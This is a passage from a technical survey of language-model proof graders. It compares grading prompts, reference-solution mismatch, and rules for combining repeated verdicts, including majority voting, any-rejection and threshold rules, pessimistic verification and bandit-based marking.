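False rejections do extra harm when they fall mainly on unusual proofs, because the benchmark then underrates models that find new methods, even if the grader's overall false rejection rate looks acceptable. The risk is most obvious with marking schemes and reference solutions, which usually describe only one or two routes. But a grader that checks steps or gives an overall verdict can also reject a valid proof that takes an unexpected route.

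### Proof B under the three designs

Suppose the writer of the marking scheme for the small theorem knows only proof A. The scheme then has checkpoints for the factorisation but no chain for remainders. Proof B, which checks the six possible remainders of $n$ on division by 6, contains none of the listed steps, though parts of it serve the same purpose.

| Checkpoint taken from proof A | Points | Part of proof B with the same role |
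|---|---|---|
| Write $n^3 - n$ as a product of three consecutive integers | 1 | Reduce the statement to the remainder $r$ |
| State that one of them is even | 1 | The six values of $r^3 - r$ are all even |
| State that one of them is a multiple of 3 | 2 | The six values are all multiples of 3 |
| Conclude that 6 divides the product because 2 and 3 have no common factor | 3 | None, because B tests division by 6 directly |

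If a grader follows this scheme literally, it gives B 0 out of 7. A grader that gives credit only for steps with a counterpart in B gives it 4. To reach the right mark, the grader has to recognize that B does not need the last step.

Flexible marking can also be too generous. Proof C looks just like B but leaves out the remainder 5, so a grader that matches roles without counting the cases gives C full marks too. Even a grader that notices the gap has no guidance on how many points to deduct for it. It could give C 1 point, because only the reduction to remainders holds for every $n$, or 6 points, because one added line would complete the proof.

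A step check doesn't compare B with a scheme, and each line of B is true or follows from earlier lines, so B should pass. It could still fail, because its six calculations give the grader more chances to raise a false alarm than A's short argument does. A strict grader may also object that B doesn't explain why only the remainder matters. Many alternative proofs replace a clever idea with a long calculation, so they have the same problem.

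A grader that gives an overall verdict relies entirely on its own mathematics. It has to work out that the six cases cover every integer, which is easy here, but on a harder problem an unfamiliar proof may rest on a lemma that the grader cannot check. If the prompt instructs it to reject whatever it doubts, it will wrongly reject the proof when the lemma is true. With a lenient prompt, it will accept the proof even when the lemma is false.

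### The mapping rule

The flexible prompt that Ma and colleagues wrote for ProofBench tells the grader how to handle a proof like B. It ranks four considerations:

1. the mathematical validity of the reasoning and the conclusion
2. constraints in the problem, such as a unique final answer or a forbidden tool
3. the marking scheme, as advice that allows a different order and different techniques
4. the reference solution, as an example of what is sufficient but not the only acceptable proof.

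The second consideration matters because a valid proof can still fail to follow the problem's instructions. If the problem required a proof by induction, B would not be an acceptable answer even though it is correct.

If a proof uses a different valid method, the grader must match its steps to checkpoints with the same logical role and award those points. It must not penalise a proof merely for using other lemmas, a different order or a correct shortcut. Deductions apply only when the underlying fault occurs in the proof, so a proof loses no points for leaving out a step that its method does not need.

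That last rule is ambiguous. Points in these schemes come from earning checkpoints, so a grader can refrain from penalising B for the missing inference and still not award the 3 points attached to it. The order of precedence favours a mark of 7, since B is valid and complete, but the prompt also asks the grader to show how the checkpoints add up to the final mark. A direct rule would avoid this conflict. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) instructed its human markers to give full credit to any logically complete proof, including one that follows a different valid path from the reference solution.

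With such a rule, mapping would matter only for incomplete proofs. Mapping these is harder, because the grader has to judge how much of the proof is done when the marking scheme does not describe its route.

The MathArena grading prompt in *Beyond Benchmarks* has the same mapping rule and the first three considerations, but no reference solution. It also gives two conflicting instructions, which lead to different marks for B. Where it lists the inputs, it says that the grader must follow the scheme when assigning points, but further down it describes matching the scheme as advisory.

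The MathArena prompt for writing marking schemes leaves even more to the grader. It permits parallel chains of checkpoints only if the official solution has several paths, and it tells the model not to add a solution of its own. The corresponding ProofBench prompt also allows a chain for a legitimate approach found in a student's submission.

The MathArena team found that some of the first schemes for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad were so rigid that they excluded even minor variations of valid approaches. The team significantly revised most of the schemes by hand before grading. Small phrasing problems still often misled the graders and became a major source of disagreement with the human marks. The mapping rule in the grading prompt evidently did not make up for a badly worded scheme.

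### Strict, flexible and basic instructions

Ma and colleagues compared the flexible prompt with a strict one, which requires the grader to follow the marking scheme, and a basic one with little guidance. All the graders had a reference solution and a marking scheme. The last column of the table shows Kendall's tau, which measures how closely a grader's ranking of proofs of the same problem matches the ranking by human marks. It is 1 if the two rankings always agree and around 0 if they are unrelated.

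| Model | Instructions | Mean absolute error | Bias | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Flexible | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| o3 | Strict | 1.10 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| o3 | Basic | 1.04 | +0.17 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flexible | 1.34 | +0.63 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strict | 1.23 | +0.32 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Basic | 1.42 | +0.83 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | Flexible | 1.37 | +0.76 | 0.48 |
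| o4-mini | Strict | 1.27 | +0.40 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | Basic | 1.36 | +0.72 | 0.44 |

Ma and colleagues suggest that o3 did best with the flexible instructions because a strong grader can reliably match an alternative derivation to equivalent checkpoints. In their view, the weaker Gemini and o4-mini need firmer guidance to avoid giving too much credit, so they recommend more rigid instructions for weaker models.

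The advice may be sound, but there is a simpler explanation for the figures than o3 being better at recognising equivalent arguments. Compared with the flexible instructions, the strict ones lowered the average mark of all three models by similar amounts, between 0.30 and 0.37 points. This brought Gemini and o4-mini, which had been too generous, closer to the human marks, and pushed o3 below them.

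The rankings also fit the suggested explanation poorly. Gemini and o4-mini both ranked proofs better with the flexible instructions, which asked them to judge equivalence, than with the strict ones. If they were bad at judging equivalence, the flexible instructions should have made their rankings worse. The difference is small, though, and each problem has only three proofs, so the rankings are weak evidence either way.

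The more basic problem is that the comparison averages over all the proofs, whatever their route. For o3, the strict instructions raised the mean absolute error by 0.13, or about 57 points over the 435 proofs in ProofBench. If the grades of eight valid proofs with unexpected methods had dropped from 7 to 0, that serious fault would account for almost all of the increase. An extra error of one point on each of 57 ordinary proofs would be a minor fault, but it would raise the average by about as much.

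The prompts also differ less than their names suggest. Ma and colleagues describe the strict version as penalising any deviation from the scheme, but the printed prompt only requires the grader to follow the scheme, and it still includes a statement that the reference solution need not be the only valid one. One of the two short prompts in the paper states the mapping rule in one sentence. The experiment therefore never tested a grader explicitly told to reject other methods.

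### Fifty disputed solutions

Examining individual marks can show whether graders penalise unusual methods. Ma and colleagues examined 50 solutions that ProofGrader, their o3 grader with the flexible instructions, marked two or more points away from the human mark in at least two of five runs. Across all of ProofBench, ProofGrader marked 12.2% of solutions more than one point too low and 10.8% more than one point too high.

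Two of the three common causes of undermarking were the double counting of a single flaw, described earlier, and a mistaken start that the solver later abandoned. On a 2023 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad problem, DeepSeek-R1 began with wrong equations, started again, and then gave a valid argument. Human markers judge the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader counted the abandoned attempt against the solution. Luong and colleagues instruct their ProofAutoGrader, in its prompt, to award full marks to a complete and correct solution even if discarded work comes before it.

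The third cause was requiring too much detail. In a solution to Problem 1 of the 2023 USA Mathematical Olympiad, o3 used a valid coordinate approach but gave one point the wrong label. ProofGrader treated all later claims about angles and collinear points as unjustified. Geometry proofs are especially vulnerable to this because they often depend on long chains of such claims.

The list does not include rejecting a valid method because it differs from the reference solution, which suggests that such rejections were not a leading cause of low marks for o3 with flexible instructions. They may still have occurred, since the list covers only common patterns and a bias against unfamiliar methods could appear as a demand for more detail. A grader may object to a missing step on an unfamiliar route when it would fill in a gap of the same size on a familiar one. Ma and colleagues do not report whether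 the coordinate solution differed from the reference.

ProofGrader also made the opposite error of giving too much credit. It rewarded false proofs that imitated the scheme's structure, as well as elaborate constructions whose conditions it had not checked. In one such construction, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an argument around a height function but never showed that certain paths do not cross, which the proof requires. ProofGrader also mistook false claims for missing explanations. It gave partial credit to a DeepSeek-R1 solution based on the claim that a certain expression is never negative, which direct counterexamples refute.

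Following the scheme more strictly would not necessarily prevent these mistakes, because a false proof can follow the scheme closely. Following it more loosely could make the grader even more likely to trust elaborate constructions, since it has to decide whether an unfamiliar construction satisfies a checkpoint. It can decide correctly only if it also checks that the construction works.

### An unusual solution with a false lemma

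Luong and colleagues report that ProofAutoGrader is occasionally too harsh on "unconventional yet correct solutions". In their detailed example, a geometry problem, the model's solution had nothing in common with the reference solution or the grading guidelines. The human marker gave it 6 out of 7, while ProofAutoGrader gave it 0.

The solution relies on a lemma about circles through a fixed point $C$ that meet three fixed lines through $C$ again at points $X$, $P$ and $Q$. According to the lemma, the tangent at $X$ always makes the same angle with the line $XC$. This is false in general but true if the segment $PQ$ always has the same slope, because the figures are then scaled copies of one another with $C$ as the centre, and scaling does not change angles. The solution left out this condition but was otherwise complete. The human marker treated the omission as a small error, whereas ProofAutoGrader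 judged the whole argument invalid because the lemma was false.

The lemma as written is false, so both marks count as rejections under the strict convention that only a complete proof passes. This is therefore not a clear case of a false rejection. The disagreement is over how many points to deduct for the error, and nothing in the guidelines for this problem could help the grader decide that.

The ProofAutoGrader prompt makes such disagreements larger than they need to be. It allows only the marks 7, 6, 1 and 0, and the 1, for partial progress, is generally given only for results that the guidelines mention. An unfamiliar solution with one flaw can therefore earn 6 if the grader considers the flaw minor, but is likely to earn 0 otherwise. An equally good attempt along the expected route could still earn the 1.

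### No separate figure for alternative proofs

To measure directly how taking a different route affects grading, one could take proofs that experts have found valid and compare how often a grader rejects those that follow the reference solution and those that differ from it. Several large test sets contain valid proofs, but their main results don't include this comparison.

Gonzalez and colleagues tested seven graders on more than 1,300 model-written proofs of 272 university-level problems, with marks from 0 to 1 and a pass mark of 0.9. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest false rejection rate, at 12.3%, which the researchers interpret as a failure to generalise beyond standard proof templates. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 marked proofs about algorithms slightly too low, and the researchers suggest that both models were probably penalising correct pseudocode that differed from what they had seen in training.

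The rejection rate is consistent with either explanation. Suppose 10% of the valid proofs take an unusual route. DeepSeek-V3 could reject all of these and 2.6% of the others, or it could reject 12.3% of each group, and the overall rate would be 12.3% in both cases. Gonzalez and colleagues give a different reason for low marks in complex analysis, which is that the graders required full derivations of standard steps that human experts allowed the solver to leave implicit.

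Their data could help settle the question. Human markers passed 67.7% of the proofs, so DeepSeek-V3 must have rejected roughly 110 valid ones. Experts could sort these, and a sample of the valid proofs it accepted, by route. However, Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that the human marks may undercount valid non-standard proofs, and a grader that made the same mistake would appear to be right.

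Gonzalez and colleagues also tested a marking scheme that penalises advanced theorems, such as the residue theorem, if the solver uses them without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks had a correlation of 0.67 with the human marks under this scheme and 0.69 under the ordinary one. They conclude that the model's own standards largely override such instructions. But the human markers used the ordinary scheme in both comparisons, so a grader that followed the new rule should have agreed with them less. The small drop could mean that GPT-5.2 Pro did not apply the rule or that few solutions broke it.

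In its standard form, IMO-GradingBench, from Luong and colleagues, gives graders only the problem and the proof, so it cannot be used to measure the effect of a reference solution. It also has no labels for the route each proof takes.

The MathArena results in *Beyond Benchmarks* are more encouraging. The automated graders and the human reviewers both gave GPT-5.4's solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad an average of 95.2%. Unless overly high marks offset overly low ones, the automated graders cannot have taken many points from valid proofs in this group. However, the team had already rewritten the marking schemes, so the result is weak evidence about unedited schemes written by a model.

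The human check was also weakest on the two geometry problems, where alternative methods were most visible. Many models replaced geometric arguments with pages of algebra, so to keep the work manageable, the reviewers assumed that the automated graders had together found every relevant issue and concentrated on marking those issues consistently. The human marks for these solutions are therefore not independent of the automated ones.

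### Swapping the reference solutions

An experiment could isolate the effect of the route by using two reference solutions for each problem, each with its own marking scheme. For the small theorem, one would be the factorisation proof and the other the proof by remainders. Experts would collect a separately written valid proof of each kind, since a copy of the reference would be too easy to recognise. The grader would mark both proofs twice, once with each reference solution and its marking scheme.

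Let $m(P, S)$ be the average mark for a proof by route $P$ when the grader has the materials for route $S$. The average loss from a mismatch is

$$\frac{m(A,A) + m(B,B) - m(A,B) - m(B,A)}{2}.$$

Each proof and each set of materials appears once in a matching pair and once in a mismatched one, so differences in the proofs' length or readability, or in the schemes' strictness, do not distort the result. On the small theorem, a literal grader would lose 7 points, compared with none for a grader that treated both routes fairly. The same calculation with rejection rates instead of marks would give the additional false rejections caused by the mismatch.

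IMO-GradingBench would be a good place to start. It contains hundreds of fully correct solutions to only 30 problems, all of which already have reference solutions and guidelines. Experts would need to sort the solutions by route and write a second reference solution and set of guidelines wherever they found more than one route. Luong and colleagues note that olympiad solutions rarely fall completely outside a scheme that covers the one or two most common approaches, so the experts might have to look elsewhere for very unusual proofs. With 200 mismatched gradings of valid proofs, a false rejection rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more if many proofs came from the same problems.

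The experts should confirm that the proofs are valid before seeing either scheme, so that the schemes do not influence their judgement. Each valid proof should also be paired with a flawed version that has a missing case or a false lemma, as B is with C. Otherwise, flexible instructions could appear to solve the problem just by making the grader accept more proofs, valid or not.

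## Repeating the grading and combining the results

A language model can give the same proof two different marks because its output is partly random. Any of the designs above can therefore run several times on one proof, with a rule to combine the results into a single mark or verdict. Some rules mainly make the grader more consistent, while others make it stricter.

### Rules for combining marks and verdicts

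If a grader marks a proof k times, the combined mark can be the mean, the median (the middle mark when the marks are in order), the most common mark or the lowest mark.

When the checks give verdicts, a majority rule rejects the proof if more than half of the checks reject it, and an any-rejection rule rejects it if at least one does. More generally, a threshold rule rejects the proof if at least m of the k checks do. Taking the lowest mark and using the any-rejection rule are both forms of pessimistic aggregation. They give the same verdict, because the lowest mark is below the pass mark exactly when at least one mark is.

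The table applies these rules to invented marks for two proofs of the small theorem, with 7 as the pass mark. Proof D contains a false sentence and deserves 5 points. Proof B is valid.

| Rule | Proof D, marked 7, 7, 5, 7, 5 | Proof B, marked 7, 7, 6, 7, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Median | 7 | 7 |
| Most common mark | 7 | 7 |
| Lowest mark | 5 | 6 |
| Majority verdict | Accept | Accept |
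| At least two rejections | Reject | Reject only if a second run objects, so accept |
| Any rejection | Reject | Reject |

Two of the five runs found D's error, but they don't change the median or the majority verdict. The lowest mark reflects the error, but it also reflects one run's unfounded objection to B. If the pass mark is 7, the mean works like the any-rejection rule, since a single 6 brings it below 7.

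### What independent checks would achieve

Let d be the probability that one check finds an error in a flawed proof, and f the probability that one check wrongly rejects a valid proof. Under the any-rejection rule, a proof passes only if all k checks pass it. If the checks are independent, the calculation is therefore the same as for false alarms on separate steps:

$$\text{error recall} = 1-(1-d)^k, \qquad \text{false rejection rate} = 1-(1-f)^k.$$

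Under a majority rule with an odd number of checks, the error recall is instead the probability that more than half of them find the error:

$$\sum_{j>k/2} \binom{k}{j} d^{\,j}(1-d)^{k-j}.$$

Replacing d with f gives the false rejection rate. The table uses d = 0.5 and f = 0.03, with ties among eight checks broken at random.

| Checks | Any rejection: error recall | Any rejection: false rejection rate | Majority: error recall | Majority: false rejection rate |
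|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 8.7% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 21.6% | 50% | under 0.01% |

With eight checks, the any-rejection rule finds almost every error but rejects more than a fifth of the valid proofs. Majority voting removes nearly all the false rejections but finds no more errors than a single check.

Majority voting lowers error recall when each check's probability d of finding an error is below one half. As the number of checks grows, the share that reject a flawed proof approaches d, so the majority almost always accepts it. For d = 0.3, recall falls from 30% with one check to 22% with three and 13% with eight. The any-rejection rule raises it to 66% with three checks and 94% with eight.

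A threshold between these extremes can give both a higher error recall and a lower false rejection rate than a single check. With d = 0.5 and f = 0.03, rejecting a proof when at least two of eight checks object gives an error recall of 96.5% and a false rejection rate of 2.2%. The choice between this rule and the any-rejection rule depends on how rare valid proofs are. If only 5% of proofs are valid, the precision of acceptance is 9% for a single check, 59% for the two-of-eight rule and 91% for the any-rejection rule with eight checks.

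### Mistakes that repeat

These calculations are too optimistic because a model that misses an error once is likely to miss it again. In the extreme case, a grader finds the same half of the errors every time. Its average error recall is 50%, as in the table, but repeating the grading would not find any more errors.

Real graders fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of language-model judges on tasks other than proofs, uses a beta-binomial model for such cases. Applied to proofs, the model lets d vary from one flawed proof to the next, with average p. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the judgements of the same proof agree in their errors, from 0 for independent judgements to 1 for identical ones. With $s = 1/\rho - 1$ and $\beta = (1-p)s$, the probability that all k checks miss the error is

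$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{s+j}.$$

The same formula gives the probability that a valid proof passes every check if p is the average false alarm rate. The next table keeps the averages at 50% and 3% and compares independent checks with checks that have a correlation of 0.5, an illustrative value.

| Any-rejection rule | Independent checks | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error recall, 3 checks | 87.5% | 68.8% |
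| False rejection rate, 3 checks | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| Error recall, 8 checks | 99.6% | 80.4% |
| False rejection rate, 8 checks | 21.6% | 7.9% |
| Precision with 5% valid proofs, 8 checks | 91% | 20% |

Correlation makes the rule reject fewer valid proofs, but also fewer flawed ones. Precision still falls sharply, because a fifth of the flawed proofs now pass and flawed proofs greatly outnumber valid ones.

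Using several models reduces the correlation between errors only if the models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined a panel of nine judges on a task that did not involve proofs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about $9/(1+8\times0.39) \approx 2.2$ independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with less than 0.1% expected if their errors were independent.

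Proof graders have the same weakness. Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the scores of different models to pick the best of several proofs, and the combinations generally did no better than their best member. The exception was a combination that included a small model trained on proofs from the same collection as the test.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a search system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron model, that accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in all 16 judgements. Eight judgements come from a version of the model trained on examples and eight from a version trained further by reinforcement learning. Measured against an independent jury's marks, the first version alone accepted eight incorrect proofs. The second version rejected six of these, which lowered the false acceptance rate from 4.5% to 1.1%.

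A third version of the model also gave the two remaining proofs full marks in all eight of its judgements. These proofs therefore passed all 24 judgements, so even a rule requiring unanimity would have accepted them. Adding the third version would also have made the system reject two correct proofs.

### Averaging five marks from o3

Repeating the grading has a clearer purpose when the aim is an accurate mark out of 7. Ma and colleagues had o3 grade ProofBench five times, using a reference solution and a marking scheme, then compared three ways of combining the marks.

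| Method | Mean absolute error | Within one point of the human mark | Kendall's tau | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single run | 0.981 | 75.5% | 0.509 | +0.018 |
| Best single run | 0.944 | 77.1% | 0.540 | +0.009 |
| Mean of five | 0.940 | 69.7% | 0.578 | +0.018 |
| Median of five | 0.926 | 77.7% | 0.540 | +0.008 |
| Most common of five | 0.926 | 75.6% | 0.523 | +0.004 |

Taking the median reduced the average error from 0.98 to 0.93 points. This is a small gain for five times the compute, and much smaller than the 0.6 points by which a marking scheme alone reduced o3's error. The median was only slightly better than the best single run, but nobody can tell in advance which run will be best.

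The mean ranked proofs of the same problem most accurately, probably because its fractions separate proofs that would otherwise tie, but it put fewer marks within one point of the human mark. For example, if a proof deserves 7 and the five runs give it 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5, the median of 6 is within one point but the mean of 5.8 is not. The median is therefore better for published marks, though a ranking can use the mean.

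The results also suggest that roughly four fifths of o3's squared error was common to every run. Taking the mean of five runs lowered the root mean square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, from 1.265 to 1.169. This is a fall of about 15% in the average squared error, compared with the 80% expected if the errors were independent and had no common part. On this estimate, even endless repetition would only lower the root mean square error to about 1.14. These figures are approximate because Ma and colleagues calculate the error separately for each problem and then average the results.

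Such a grader has little bias to correct, so taking the lowest of its five marks would make it too harsh. Pessimistic aggregation makes more sense for verdicts, where the main problem is often missed errors.

### Three versions of pessimistic verification

Huang and colleagues (first released in November 2025, presented at ICML 2026) studied three forms of the any-rejection rule. The simple version checks the whole proof n times with the same prompt. The vertical version reads the proof once, in separate chunks with a fixed maximum number of lines. It found more errors with smaller chunks, but a proof with an obvious mistake takes as much work to check as one with a subtle mistake.

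The progressive version combines the two and stops early:

1. The model checks the whole proof. If it finds an error, it rejects the proof and stops.
2. The method cuts the proof in half and has the model check each half in a separate call.
3. If neither half contains an error, the method cuts each of them in half again and repeats the process.
4. The proof passes if no check has found an error after n rounds. A minimum chunk size keeps the pieces from becoming too short.

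Each call still contains the problem and the complete proof, with an instruction to look for errors only in the marked passage. With $n$ rounds, the method uses at most $1, 2, 4, \ldots, 2^{n-1}$ checks per round, for a total of $2^n-1$. A 24-line proof with three rounds and a minimum passage length of six lines needs up to seven checks: one on the whole proof, two on 12-line halves and four on 6-line quarters. A valid proof needs all seven, but grading may end after the first check if the proof is obviously flawed.

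The prompts are deliberately lenient, with instructions to accept a passage whose faults are minor and easily repaired and to reject it only for a critical error. Leniency matters under an any-rejection rule because a grader that is only occasionally too strict can still reject many valid proofs. The strict GIMO prompt would therefore be a poor choice here.

### More errors found, and more valid proofs rejected

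In a preliminary test on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, Huang and colleagues found that majority voting had almost no effect, while simple pessimistic verification improved steadily with more checks. They explain that any one check is unlikely to find an error, so a majority vote tends to overrule the checks that do.

That explanation needs refinement, because a single check by GPT-5-mini found about two thirds of the flawed proofs. If every flawed proof had that same chance of detection, voting would have helped. More likely, the model usually catches the errors in some proofs and usually misses those in others. Voting then corrects occasional misses in the first group but discards occasional detections in the second, so the total number of flawed proofs found stays about the same.

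The next table compares a single check by GPT-5-mini with the progressive version, using up to seven checks, on all 1,000 proofs.

| | Single check | Progressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Error recall | 66% (calculated) | 81.6% |
| Balanced F1 | 76.8% | 83.3% |

About 30% of these proofs are fully correct, so the progressive version rejected roughly 110 more flawed proofs and 20 more valid ones. If only 5% were valid and the rates stayed the same, precision would rise from about 12% to 20%, but most accepted proofs would still be flawed. The loss of valid proofs may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a manual review found that many of the rejections were justified.

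The method improved balanced F1 for almost every model that Huang and colleagues tested. Weaker models tended to improve more, but also to wrongly reject more valid proofs. GPT-5 supplied the labels for one of the three datasets, so the scores on that dataset measure agreement with GPT-5 rather than with human experts.

### What the additional checks cost

Repeated checking can take a great deal of compute. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeekMath-V2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 check every candidate proof 64 separate times, and solving one olympiad problem can take thousands of model calls. Their own measurements show how much the choice of method matters. The token counts below treat each input token as one eighth of an output token because input tokens are cheaper.

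| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Single check | 78% | 2,976 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini | Simple version, 12 checks | 87% | 35,676 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive version, up to 7 checks | 85% | 7,147 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B | Single check | 52% | 3,089 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B | Simple version, 12 checks | 77% | 40,667 | $0.0175 |
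| Qwen3-30B | Progressive version, up to 7 checks | 79% | 11,680 | $0.0049 |

With GPT-5-mini, the progressive version came within two points of the simple version at a fifth of the cost. With Qwen3-30B, it scored slightly higher than the simple version at less than a third of the cost. Users can adjust how long GPT-5-mini reasons, and both versions improved its verdicts more per token than longer reasoning did.

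Stopping at the first error would achieve part of this saving without splitting the proof. The simple version used 12 times as many tokens as a single check, so it evidently completed all 12 checks even when the first had found an error. If about 30% of the 300 proofs in this comparison are valid, as in the full set, GPT-5-mini's first check rejects about half of the proofs. Stopping after those rejections would have reduced the simple version's average from 12 checks to fewer than 7. The progressive version would still have used fewer tokens, but by a smaller margin.

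The same figures show that false alarms strongly tend to recur on the same proofs. GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected 7.7% of the valid proofs in a single check of this sample. If its errors were independent, at least one of 12 checks would reject 62% of the valid proofs, and the balanced F1 could not exceed 55%. The measured balanced F1 was 87%, which is possible only if the 12 checks together rejected at most 23% of the valid proofs. Most valid proofs evidently pass every check, while a few are rejected repeatedly.

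### Using the verdicts to improve a solution

Better checking should also help a model that revises its own proofs. Huang and colleagues built a loop in which Gemini 3 Pro writes a solution, checks it and revises it when it finds an error. They marked the final solutions to the 2025 IMO problems by hand.

| | No checking | Simple version, 12 checks | Progressive version, up to 15 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
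| Problem 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Problem 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Problem 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Problem 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Problem 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 42 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| Tokens used | 129,000 | 1,310,000 | 985,000 |

The loop with progressive checks scored nine points more than the model alone but used almost eight times as many tokens. Nearly all of its advantage over the simple loop comes from Problem 1, and each method attempted the six problems only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On Problem 5, both loops scored lower than the model alone.

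Only one of the six final solutions from the progressive loop earned full marks. The token counts stop when the checker accepts a solution, which suggests that the checker accepted several flawed ones, including two that earned no marks. The same model wrote and checked these proofs, so it may have repeated its mistakes when checking them.

Huang and colleagues also tried the loop on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of 12 very hard problems with known final answers. They ran every setting three times. Accuracy rose significantly over successive revisions, although the model sometimes damaged a correct solution. The progressive version needed fewer tokens for comparable results. They measured only the accuracy of final answers, so the results do not show whether the proofs became more rigorous.

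In such a loop, a false rejection does less harm than in a benchmark. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* points out that a wrongly rejected proof keeps its high average score, usually remains a candidate for refinement, and can still become the final submission if the system accepts nothing else. A false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof. The any-rejection rule therefore suits a search better than a one-time examination, where a rejection is final.

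### Deciding which objections count

Requiring more than one objection to reject a proof protects valid proofs from a single mistaken objection. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested this "minority veto" on outputs other than proofs, using 14 model judges. A majority vote rejected only 19.2% of the invalid outputs. Rejecting an output when at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid ones. Most invalid outputs still passed, because no threshold helps when too few judges notice the problem. The best threshold depends on the judges and the task, so four out of 14 is not a general recommendation.

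Another approach is to judge an objection by its content instead of by how many checks raise it. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for mathematical research in which several reviewers read the whole proof and their reports are merged in stages. Merging combines duplicate criticisms but keeps distinct ones. One concrete, fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many general approvals the proof receives. Reviewers must tie each defect to a particular claim or section, which makes a mistaken objection easier to refute.

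Designers who use an any-rejection rule need to know how often a single vote decides the outcome. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* rejects a proof if any of eight reviews finds an error. In its human check of the verifier, experts examine a separate sample of proofs that passed exactly seven reviews, because a single vote decided the verdict on each of them. If most of the lone objections are wrong, the rule should require two rejections.

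Technical failures can also be mistaken for rejections. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a proof-search system with three verifiers, based on Gemini, GPT and Claude. In one round, the Gemini and GPT verifiers rejected a proof for mathematical reasons, while the call to Claude failed. The system recorded the failure as a rejection, so its records showed a unanimous verdict although only two verifiers had returned one.

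The proof in that example deserved to fail, but under an any-rejection rule, a failed call could cause a valid proof to be rejected. If 1% of calls fail and the system counts each failure as a rejection, eight checks reject 7.7% of the proofs that would otherwise be accepted. The system should record a missing verdict as missing and repeat the call.

### Choosing the best judgement

Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that when a model judged a proof several times, at least one judgement often identified the actual mistake, even when most missed it. They therefore had the model compare its judgements and choose the most convincing one. This procedure can select a minority judgement that gives a good reason, without automatically accepting every objection.

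They tested it on the 204 competition proofs and on solutions to the 19 problems with whole-number answers. In both the ordinary method and the new one, the final verdict was the majority of five results.

| Model | Method | Valid competition proofs accepted | Precision on competition proofs | Precision on answer problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Ordinary judgements | 99% | 46% | 86% |
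| GPT-OSS-120B | Chosen judgements | 91% | 54% | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B | Ordinary judgements | almost 100% | 23% | 60% |
| Qwen3-30B | Chosen judgements | 94% | 31% | 66% |

From these figures, the number of flawed competition proofs that each model accepted fell by about a third, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell by 5 to 8 percentage points. The method may simply have made the graders stricter. To show that the comparison itself helps, an experiment would have to test it against a threshold rule that rejects the same share of valid proofs.

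A separate model can also choose among the judgements. Ospanov and colleagues generated 16 judgements of each of their 48 proofs with planted errors, then had four existing reward models pick one. This was not consistently better than taking the most common mark. For Kimi K2.5, kappa fell from 0.28 to between 0.12 and 0.20, so recognising a good judgement of a proof is apparently itself hard.

Choosing among judgements did not help Mahdavi and colleagues select the best of several proofs either. For that task, they usually average the verdicts, so an objection in one judgement already lowers a proof's score. Selection improved with more judgements up to about 32 per proof, then levelled off.

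This kind of limit is expected. If a model accepts a proof half the time, the standard error of its measured acceptance rate is 18 percentage points after eight judgements and 9 after 32. Halving it again would take 128 judgements. Even knowing the rate exactly would not help if the model accepts a flawed proof more often than a valid one.

### Testing every possible mark

Repeating the same prompt works poorly if the model gives the same wrong mark every time. In the test by Ospanov and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed with one another on 38 of the 48 proofs, and its most common mark was no more accurate than the mark from a single attempt. The low sampling temperature of 0.1, which makes output less random, probably contributed to the agreement. Huang and colleagues used 1.0 to obtain more varied judgements.

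MABGrader, which Ospanov and colleagues introduced in October 2026, gets varied responses by changing the prompt. It first prompts the model to argue for each mark from 0 to 7 in a separate call. The same model then rates how fair one of these marks is from 1 to 5, and the method converts this rating to a number between 0 and 1.

The remaining problem is which marks to test again. MABGrader treats them as the arms of a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. After rating each mark once, it chooses the mark g with the highest value of

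$$\hat{\mu}_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_g$ is the mark's average rating so far, $N_g$ the number of its ratings and $t$ the current round. The second term favours marks with few ratings, and the constant c controls how strongly. In the main experiments c was 0.25 and the model gave 16 ratings in total. Suppose that one mark leads by a single step on the five-point scale and that all ratings stay the same. The leader then receives the ratings in rounds 9 to 11, and a runner-up gets another chance in round 12.

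The table compares MABGrader with the most common of 16 ordinary marks. Both methods had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

| Model | Kappa, most common mark | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, most common mark | Bias, MABGrader |
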